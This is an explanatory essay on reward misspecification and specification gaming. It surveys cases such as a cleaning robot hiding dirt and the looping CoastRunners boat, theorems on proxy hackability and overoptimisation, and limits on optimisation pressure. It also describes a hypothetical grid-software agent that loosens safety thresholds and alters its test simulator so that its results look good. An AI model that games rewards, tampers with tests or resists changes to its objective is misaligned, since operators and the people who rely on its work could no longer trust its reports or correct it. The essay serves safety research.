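Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of shaping reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a potential will speed up learning, and a badly chosen one could lead the agent to explore in the wrong direction.

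A more serious limit is that the theorem preserves the best policy for the reward the designer wrote, even if that reward is wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted squares that didn't look dirty, and Osei added potential-based shaping to guide it towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 practice episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count, but it had covered two patches of dirt and taken none to the bin.

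This result comes from a single layout, so it doesn't show how often a robot would learn to hide dirt. But Osei also compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and averaged 24.0 on the sensor's count, while the other took dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9. The sensor's reward gave the robot no reason to prefer the bin, and potential-based shaping could not change that because it leaves the ranking of policies the same.

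## How a written objective departs from what its author wants

The reward for Osei's cleaning robot treated hidden dirt the same as dirt in the bin. This kind of difference between the written and intended objectives is a misspecification. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the written objective but defeats the intended one. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the written objective is a training reward.

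An objective can be misspecified for a long time without an agent gaming it. If Osei's robot had never tried the rug, the flaw in its reward might have gone unnoticed.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks was difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over, which left its bottom face at the top. This was a success for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found an easy way to earn the reward, and a failure only for someone who wanted the blocks stacked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, complain that terms like "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective.

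AlphaGo's move 37 is another case of an optimiser finding a solution its designers had not expected. Krakovna and colleagues put the move and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Someone has to compare the result with what the designer wanted.

### Preferences left out

In the Greek myth, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found that his food and drink turned to gold as well. He wanted gold, but he also wanted to eat, and he didn't think to say so.

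In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner wanted bottles that people would buy, but the program didn't account for demand.

Wiener worried as much about speed as about the objective. People usually correct a bad instruction by watching what happens and stepping in, but a machine may act too fast for that. He wrote that if we can't interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have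 to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win according to those rules even if doing so destroyed the country.

An objective gives zero weight to any preference it omits, so an optimiser will accept any loss on that preference for the smallest gain elsewhere. Suppose a self-driving car's objective counts only journey time and collisions. If braking hard at every junction saves two seconds, the objective favours it, even if the passengers arrive feeling sick. The objective ranks two seconds above the passengers' comfort, though the designer may never have decided that it should.

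A designer may have to remember many things when writing an objective. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside, such as pollution and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. The designer has to find a way to measure each one and decide how much it counts.

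### Measures that stand in for the goal

Sometimes the designer remembers what matters but measures something else. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, for example, earns points for collecting dirt, so it can score more by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. If a room contains 100 grams of dirt, and each round of cleaning and dumping takes ten minutes, the robot can complete 48 rounds in an eight-hour shift and collect 4.8 kilograms, while a robot that cleans the room once and stops collects 100 grams.

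In 2016, researchers at OpenAI encountered a real case of the same problem in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game also awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, as was standard, and assumed that it would reflect success in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent still scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

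Awarding points for targets might have worked on a different course. If the targets had not reappeared, or if there had been no lagoon to circle in, the agent would probably have had to move along the track to earn more points. To check a reward function, a designer therefore has to know both what it rewards and which of the rewarded events can be repeated, and how easily.

Rewarding a clean floor would stop the vacuum cleaner from dumping dirt, but *Intelligent Agents* points out that two robots can achieve the same average cleanliness in different ways. One might do a mediocre job all day, while the other cleans energetically and takes long breaks. Both would earn the same score, although a household could easily prefer one to the other.

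### Constraints nobody stated

Third, a designer can be mistaken about what is possible. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The simulator's physics allowed this, and the designer had never thought to forbid it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues repeatedly ran into unintended behavior from agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, walls and ramps. At first the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a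 ramp out through the outer wall, so the seekers couldn't use it.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because such a bug is only one example of a false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. Someone who builds a system to manage traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no security holes.

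In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to look for a circuit that produced a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, instead of generating the signal itself. The waves were steady enough to pass because the scoring procedure sampled the output for only two milliseconds.

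### Two accounts from StarCraft

Stories like these mostly circulate as anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues set out to document some of them properly, and in August 2026 published 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Sixteen were new, and came directly from the researchers involved. The rest came from papers, blog posts and interviews. Twelve of the 26 illustrate a distinction between flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, with six accounts of each. (Many of the others are about superhuman play, language models or scientific discovery.)

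The same project illustrates both sides of the distinction. In 2019 Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of training battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier in a small army. The agents were supposed to learn to coordinate their attacks. Beginners rarely win, so the designers also rewarded damage to an enemy's health or protective shield.

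Some enemy units can regenerate their shields. The agents learned to stop short of killing these units, wait for the shields to recover and then attack again, because a dead enemy would have provided no more reward. The designers had rewarded every loss of shield points without deducting anything for recovery. If they had deducted a point for each shield point an enemy regained, draining a shield and letting it recover would have earned nothing overall.

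The second account comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same project. In some early experiments, the researchers left out the rewards for damage. The agents' results improved during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator gave them control. StarCraft's built-in program, which is quite good at the game, then took over and fought for them.

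The objective was sound in this case, at least as a description of who should win. But the researchers wanted their agents to win, and had assumed that nobody else could. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues say that if the researchers had instead penalised agents for crossing it, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. So the distinction depends partly on which repair the designer chooses, although it's still useful to know that both exist.

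A collection of striking stories offers some evidence of how training faults come to light. In both StarCraft accounts, the reward was rising, and the researchers had to look at the agents' behaviour to discover the problem. The collection can't show how often training goes wrong, because nobody wrote down the runs in which nothing odd happened.

Once someone has found a gap, they can often close it. Osei trained a second robot with recorded examples of proper cleaning and two added penalties, one for covering dirt and one for still holding dirt at the end of an episode. It scored 23 on the sensor, the same as the first robot, but never used the rug and took two of the four patches of dirt to the bin. Osei proved that in this small world the two penalties account for the whole difference between dirt that vanishes from the sensor and dirt that reaches the bin. The proof was possible because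 Osei had built the world and knew every way to cheat in it.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues used research on self-driving cars to test whether these are careless mistakes that experts working on a serious problem would avoid. They collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten described its task thoroughly.

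They then applied a series of simple checks. One was whether the reward encouraged a style of driving instead of measuring results. At least 13 of the 19 did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes sounds harmless, but it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. (Designers can add hints safely with potential-based shaping, but none of the publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely discussed a guarantee of that kind.)

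Another check compared two cases. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 30 points if it crashes. A completed trip scores 100 and staying parked scores 0. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20, so the objective ranks crashing above staying parked, although its author would presumably prefer the parked car.

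A larger penalty would fix that comparison, but it might still be much too small. To find out, Knox and colleagues used the continuity axiom from expected utility theory. They looked for the probability *p* of a successful trip at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

Suppose the designer in the example raises the penalty to 1,000 points, so that a crash halfway scores −950. Setting out then breaks even when 100*p* = 950(1 − *p*), which makes *p* about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres. A designer who wanted no more than one crash per million kilometres would need a penalty of 10 million points.

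Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. Their estimate is rough, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply, but correcting for these would make little difference to a factor of 2,000.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. A beginner crashes constantly, and if every crash carries a penalty of 10 million points, the best thing it can learn is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the designer should then treat the small penalty as a temporary teaching aid and raise it as the car improves, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Otherwise the designer has changed the definition of good driving to make it easier to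 learn.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving research, and suspected this was because designers had already removed the obvious ones by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, trains an agent, dislikes something about the result, adjusts the reward and tries again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way.

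*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, examines how trial and error affects the design of reward functions. In a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The paper also uses a tiny task in which an agent lives on a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for the task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

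They compared 5,196 such reward functions while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. Some rewards that produced good results with one setting produced bad results with another, and the rankings of the rewards under different settings were largely uncorrelated. A designer who tunes a reward until the agent behaves well may therefore have found numbers that suit only one algorithm, and the tuning may be worthless if someone later trains the agent with a different one.

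Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for this task, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. The researchers judged that 68 per cent of the experts had overfitted their rewards, using numbers that suited their algorithm or settings too closely. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote rewards that were highest for behaviour they did not want.

The experts typically asked how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. But a learning algorithm adds the numbers up over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being thirsty, which looks like a sensible order. An agent that goes back and forth between food and water might, in every 20 steps, be fed for 8, hungry for 6 and thirsty for 6. It earns 8 + 3 − 6 = 5 points, or 0.25 per step. An agent that never leaves the water might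 be thirsty on one step in ten and merely hungry on the rest, and so earn 0.35 per step. It does better by never eating. (The figures are invented, but they show how three reasonable judgements can add up to the wrong task.)

The participants had only four numbers to choose and knew exactly what the true score was. Designers of real products rarely have either advantage. But a company can test a product for much longer than a study participant can, and trial and error isn't always a mistake. Knox and colleagues approve of changing a reward when watching the agent has taught the designer something about what good performance is.

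Researchers have since looked for ways to check a reward before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches the preferences of a person affected by it. The measure depends on the person reporting those preferences reliably.

### Engagement on social media

Social media companies would like to show people posts that are worth their time, but it's much easier to count clicks, likes and replies, so the companies' systems commonly rank posts by how many of these each post is likely to get.

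Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared ranking by engagement with what users said they wanted. In early 2023 they asked several hundred Twitter users about the posts the algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection had more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, but not the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preference reduced the anger and hostility, though it might also have shown people fewer opposing views. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure, since people may give the answer they think they ought to give.

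In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell makes the stronger claim that these algorithms learn to change their users, because a person with more predictable tastes is easier to supply with things to click on. The mechanism is possible in principle. Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a navigation system that gets credit for satisfying people by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In simulations, recommendation systems that learn to maximise long-term engagement have also shifted the preferences of artificial users.

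The evidence from real users is mixed. In an experiment on X before the 2024 US election, changing how many hostile political posts people saw for ten days shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, Facebook and Instagram users who got a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

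Neither experiment tests Russell's claim directly, because a feed, like a newspaper, can change people without any algorithm having learned to change them. To establish his claim, researchers would need to show that an algorithm chose certain posts because of their later effect on users. Training a system to maximise engagement over months could reward that effect, but training it only to predict the next click would not. Outsiders generally don't know enough about how companies train their systems to tell whether an algorithm has learned to do this.

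### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Designers write objectives with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a reward may work in all of those situations and then fail when a robot meets, say, a type of terrain that its designer never considered. (They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants.)

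In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a misspecified reward with an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover everything. Nobody can foresee every event that might affect a business deal. Writing down even the foreseeable ones would cost too much, and some of what matters, such as whether an employee made a real effort, is hard to prove in court. Economists therefore treat incomplete contracts as normal.

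Contracts still work fairly well because people fill in the gaps. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and doesn't mention a vase that stands in the way. The worker walks around it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes quickly has no reason to avoid the vase. The worker relies on things the agreement leaves out, including ordinary manners, the customs of the trade and a good idea of what a court or the employer would say about a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that better rewards won't be enough, and that machines will also need some way to learn and apply the norms people use to complete their agreements.

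The comparison explains why an instruction that is adequate for a person can be disastrous for an optimiser, but it gives less guidance on how to build a better machine. A robot that breaks the vase doesn't risk having to pay for it or losing its job, as a worker might, unless someone writes a comparable loss into its objective. Norms also vary by region. Knox and colleagues note differences in values and driving culture, so the same car might need a different objective in each region.

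## Whether stronger optimisation makes a flawed objective more harmful

Many AI researchers think that a flawed objective generally does more harm as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. For example, suppose a robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room but not penalised for breaking a vase in its way. A clumsy robot may never reach the vase, but one that has learned the fastest route will break it. Some researchers have proved versions of the claim, but their proofs assume conditions that real systems may not meet.

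### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the point beyond economics, and the law is now usually given in her version, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

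For example, a low admission rate might once have been some evidence that a university was good. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that universities rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and improve their ratings. The correlation came from universities that weren't trying to lower their admission rates, so it was a poor guide to what would happen once they tried.

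David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four kinds, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A school test can illustrate all four. In a regressional failure, the pupil with the top score is probably both able and lucky, and so does worse next time. In an extremal failure, the test measures ability well over the normal range of scores but not at the very top. In a causal failure, the school coaches pupils in test technique, which raises their scores without teaching them the subject. In an adversarial failure, someone with other aims exploits the test, perhaps by selling the answers.

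Regressional failures are often mild. The top scorer on a test may disappoint, but is still likely to be better than a pupil picked at random. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that more optimisation always makes things worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about all these mechanisms and says their effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

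### How value can rise and then fall

One argument for expecting harm has three premises:

- The objective leaves out something that people value.
- The thing left out competes for resources with something the objective rewards.
- The optimiser is strong enough to take those resources.

The conclusion is that if optimisation continues for long enough, it will eventually reduce the value people get.

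Suppose a town has 100 hectares of land, of which *a* are housing, *b* are parks and the rest are idle. The true value of the land to the town is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hectare of either kind is worth less than the one before. The council has a planning system allocate the land, and rewards it only for housing.

| Housing | Parks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
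| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

At first the system builds on idle land and the town benefits. Once the idle land runs out, the system can add housing only by building on parks. Another hectare of housing is then worth about 1/80 and a hectare of parks about 1/20, so the town loses roughly four times as much as it gains. By the time housing reaches 96 hectares, the town is worse off than it was at the start. A council that judged the system on its first 60 hectares would have seen only improvement.

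Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that swapping parks for housing eventually lowers the true value, as it does here because of diminishing returns. If the true value were *a* + *b*, swapping a hectare of parks for a hectare of housing would leave it unchanged, and it would stay at 100 after the idle land ran out.

### When an omission guarantees harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this argument. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy objective depends on only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources restrict the possible combinations, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy towards its highest possible value.

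The theorem has two main conditions:

- For every level of utility *u*, the feasible states with a utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

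The town's logarithms satisfy the compactness condition, but the sum *a* + *b* would not. The condition on the minimum also matters, because if the law protected 10 hectares of parks, the system would stop at 90 hectares of housing, with a value of 6.80. That is below the peak but still above the starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a company that recommends content and whose utility depends on advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy could include only two of the four. Utility rose at first and later fell for every pair they chose.

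The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't show how soon harm occurs. In practice, laws, competitors and angry customers often set minimums for what an objective omits. A company that wanted to rely on these minimums would have to check that they were high enough and that its system couldn't get round them.

### When nobody can game a proxy

Skalse and colleagues studied when a proxy can be simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

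They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward function gives one number per room.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. In the bottom row, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two total only 2.5. A proxy can leave out details as long as they don't add up to more than something it includes.

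Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. In the top row, for example, the proxy ignores the kitchen. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy prefers the first robot by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second by 1.5 to 0.6.

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a robot can use any policy, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and a robot that can act randomly can adjust those frequencies by tiny amounts. Outside the two exceptions,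 some small adjustment raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. This holds even if the robot is restricted to policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy.

If the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. But finding one may require knowing the true reward, which the designer could not write down.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the reversal causes only a trivial loss or no learning algorithm would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot could in theory get a low proxy score by solving climate change instead, which would make its proxy hackable but is no cause for concern. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but experiments are needed to show whether stronger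 optimisation does harm in practice.

### Experiments with increasing optimisation

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt wrote flawed rewards for several kinds of environment and trained agents on them. According to Skalse and colleagues, the agents hacked the reward in five of the nine settings. In some training curves, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who extrapolated from the early part of such a curve would not have predicted the collapse.

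Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, which are neural networks that predict human judgements. They optimised a system against one reward model and measured the result with another, whose scores they treated as the truth. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the first model's score kept rising as optimisation continued, but the second model's score peaked and then declined. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* cites similar results by Pang and colleagues for text generation.

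In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, the "true" score came from a fixed neural network that stood in for people. This let them measure the score as often as they liked, but the network lacks some of people's quirks and may have others of its own. A score can also fall from its peak without falling below its starting point. In the town example, a system that stopped at 90 hectares of housing would be past its peak but would still have done more good than harm.

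*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) showed that a learned reward can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy much worse than the best one. This can happen because the error is an average over the behaviour in the data, and an optimiser may settle on behaviour that hardly appears there.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to reduce the true value, so developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how far they optimise. But if the decline is gradual and someone can measure the true value from time to time, stopping when it starts to fall may be enough. Their argument is stronger where the collapse is sudden or the damage is permanent.

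### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences to make it safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes, and agents that know their environment well enough to choose the best policy for the objective.

One argument is that the danger of a bad objective comes from the competence of the system pursuing it. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would do everything it could to produce the outcomes that objective favoured, and these might look nothing like the world people want.

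Their first theorem uses three numbers:

- *V* is the safety threshold. They count an expected true reward below *V* as catastrophic.
- *ε* is a baseline term for what happens when a capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to human preferences. It equals the average true reward plus half the standard deviation.
- *p* is attainability. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest of these averages is *p*.

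If the agent is to reach the safety threshold, the number of bits of information that its objective contains about the true preferences must be at least

(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*ε*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *ε*))].

A toy calculation shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Now suppose the outcomes fall at random into ten groups and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The designer then needs a contingency plan that identifies a safe outcome in every group, which takes about 100 bits. If it is enough for the agent to be safe half the time, the formula gives about 40 bits.

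With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, the part in square brackets is about 3.98, so the bound is about 4 million bits. That is 500 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A company could easily supply this much information. (The bound is only a minimum, so supplying it wouldn't guarantee safety.)

Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. They suggest that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. With the same threshold, the part in square brackets would reach a terabyte only if the baseline term were 1 divided by a number with nearly five trillion digits.

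Such a value is possible. If an outcome is a terabyte of records, almost every possible outcome is gibberish, and only a minute share is anything a person would want. But people usually describe what they want with statements such as "no blackouts", which rule out a vast number of records at once, rather than by listing acceptable records one at a time.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

The theorem rules out that kind of description because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that people would hate a blackout on Tuesday would reveal nothing about whether they would mind one on Wednesday.

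Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove a second theorem in which outcomes form groups. Outcomes in a group have the same reward, but the groups are still independent of one another. The formula stays the same except that *p* now applies to whole groups. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

The bound depends heavily on that last claim. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, the bound remains 4 million bits. If they are independent, the agent has a probability of about 0.63 of being able to reach at least one outcome in a given group, and the bound falls to about 6 bits. Real tasks presumably lie between these cases, and the theorem doesn't determine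 where.

The theorems also assume that what people value is independent of what the agent can bring about. This is doubtful, because people have spent a long time making the things they want easier to get. For example, a hot meal is easier to deliver in a city full of kitchens than in a random arrangement of the same bricks and pipes.

Another assumption is that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises its objective. Trained systems fall short of this. Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall into three errors: the model is too limited to represent the best policy, the training data are an imperfect sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops before finding the best fit to the data. They don't find this reassuring, because a system that fails to maximise its written objective won't necessarily achieve the intended one.

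Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising an objective while people use it. Some researchers worry that it may behave as though it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave this question open.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem shows how a designer who can supply only a little information can use it safely. They start with the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, and give each the same probability. They then shift probability towards policies that score well on the proxy, making each policy's probability proportional to e^(*λ* × proxy score), where *λ* sets the strength of the shift.

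The theorem is that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive *λ* for which the agent does better on average than it would with no information. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may be truly better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law because the optimisation pressure has to be just right.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 possible policies:

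- 500 do nothing, with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.
- 499 are helpful, with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1.
- One exploits a flaw, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −10.

The averages change with *λ* as follows:

| *λ* | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 1.98 | −9.76 |

Weak optimisation mostly moves probability from the useless policies to the helpful ones, but strong optimisation moves nearly all of it to the single harmful policy, which was too rare to matter at the start.

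The theorem proves that a good setting exists but gives no way of finding it, and the improvement could be tiny. Developers already use similar limits when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Quantilizers also limit optimisation, by picking at random from the better-scoring options. However, a limit strong enough to prevent the worst policies may also prevent the best ones. For example, a company that wants an AI system to find a cure nobody has thought of can't keep the system close to what people already do.

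### Patching each failure as it appears

An obvious objection to the theorems about fixed objectives is that designers can change a bad objective. For example, OpenAI did not have to keep training its boat on the same score after the boat went round in circles.

Marklund and colleagues consider this objection with an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while both measures look excellent. The grid's operator could forbid these two tricks after discovering them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can typically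 patch any particular failure, but they reply that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

This is a good reply to someone who plans to finish the list before switching the system on. It is less convincing against someone who can keep adding to the list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work supports the objection in that case. They let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, and each new proxy should include the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the town, the council would start rewarding parks once they became scarce. The person can keep gaining if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between reviews.

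They also considered a robot that leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. In the town, this robot would stop at 80 hectares of housing and 20 of parks, with a value of 7.38. Combining the two methods eventually reaches the best possible result, which for the town is 50 hectares of each and a value of 7.82. But it is hard to make a robot leave attributes unchanged when nobody has told it what they are.

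Patching depends on several conditions. Unless the robot is assumed not to waste resources, the only safe course in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy any amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The interval between reviews also matters. If the council checks after the system has built on 5 hectares of parks, the town's value has fallen only from 7.38 to 7.15. If it checks after 19 hectares, the value has fallen to 4.60, and nobody can quickly replace old woodland. Patching would also fail if the system prevented the person from changing its objective.

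Patching therefore works well for failures that people notice in time and can afford to suffer once. Most known cases of specification gaming are of this kind, partly because they happened in games and simulations. The blackout is different. The operator might learn about the loosened thresholds only when the grid failed, and the patch would come too late for anyone who depended on the power. (A system that learned people's preferences as it worked might not have to wait for a failure.)

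### Suboptimal and catastrophic performance

A system can be very useful even if its result is not the best possible. With 80 hectares of housing and 20 of parks, the town is 0.44 below the best value but much better off than before. A theorem that a flawed objective leads to suboptimal results would apply equally to this case and to a disaster.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates the two with a pair of reference values. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so the definition also needs a measure of how bad the harm is.

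The orthogonal value is the expected value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it is calculated from a sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one the shortest computer program can describe.

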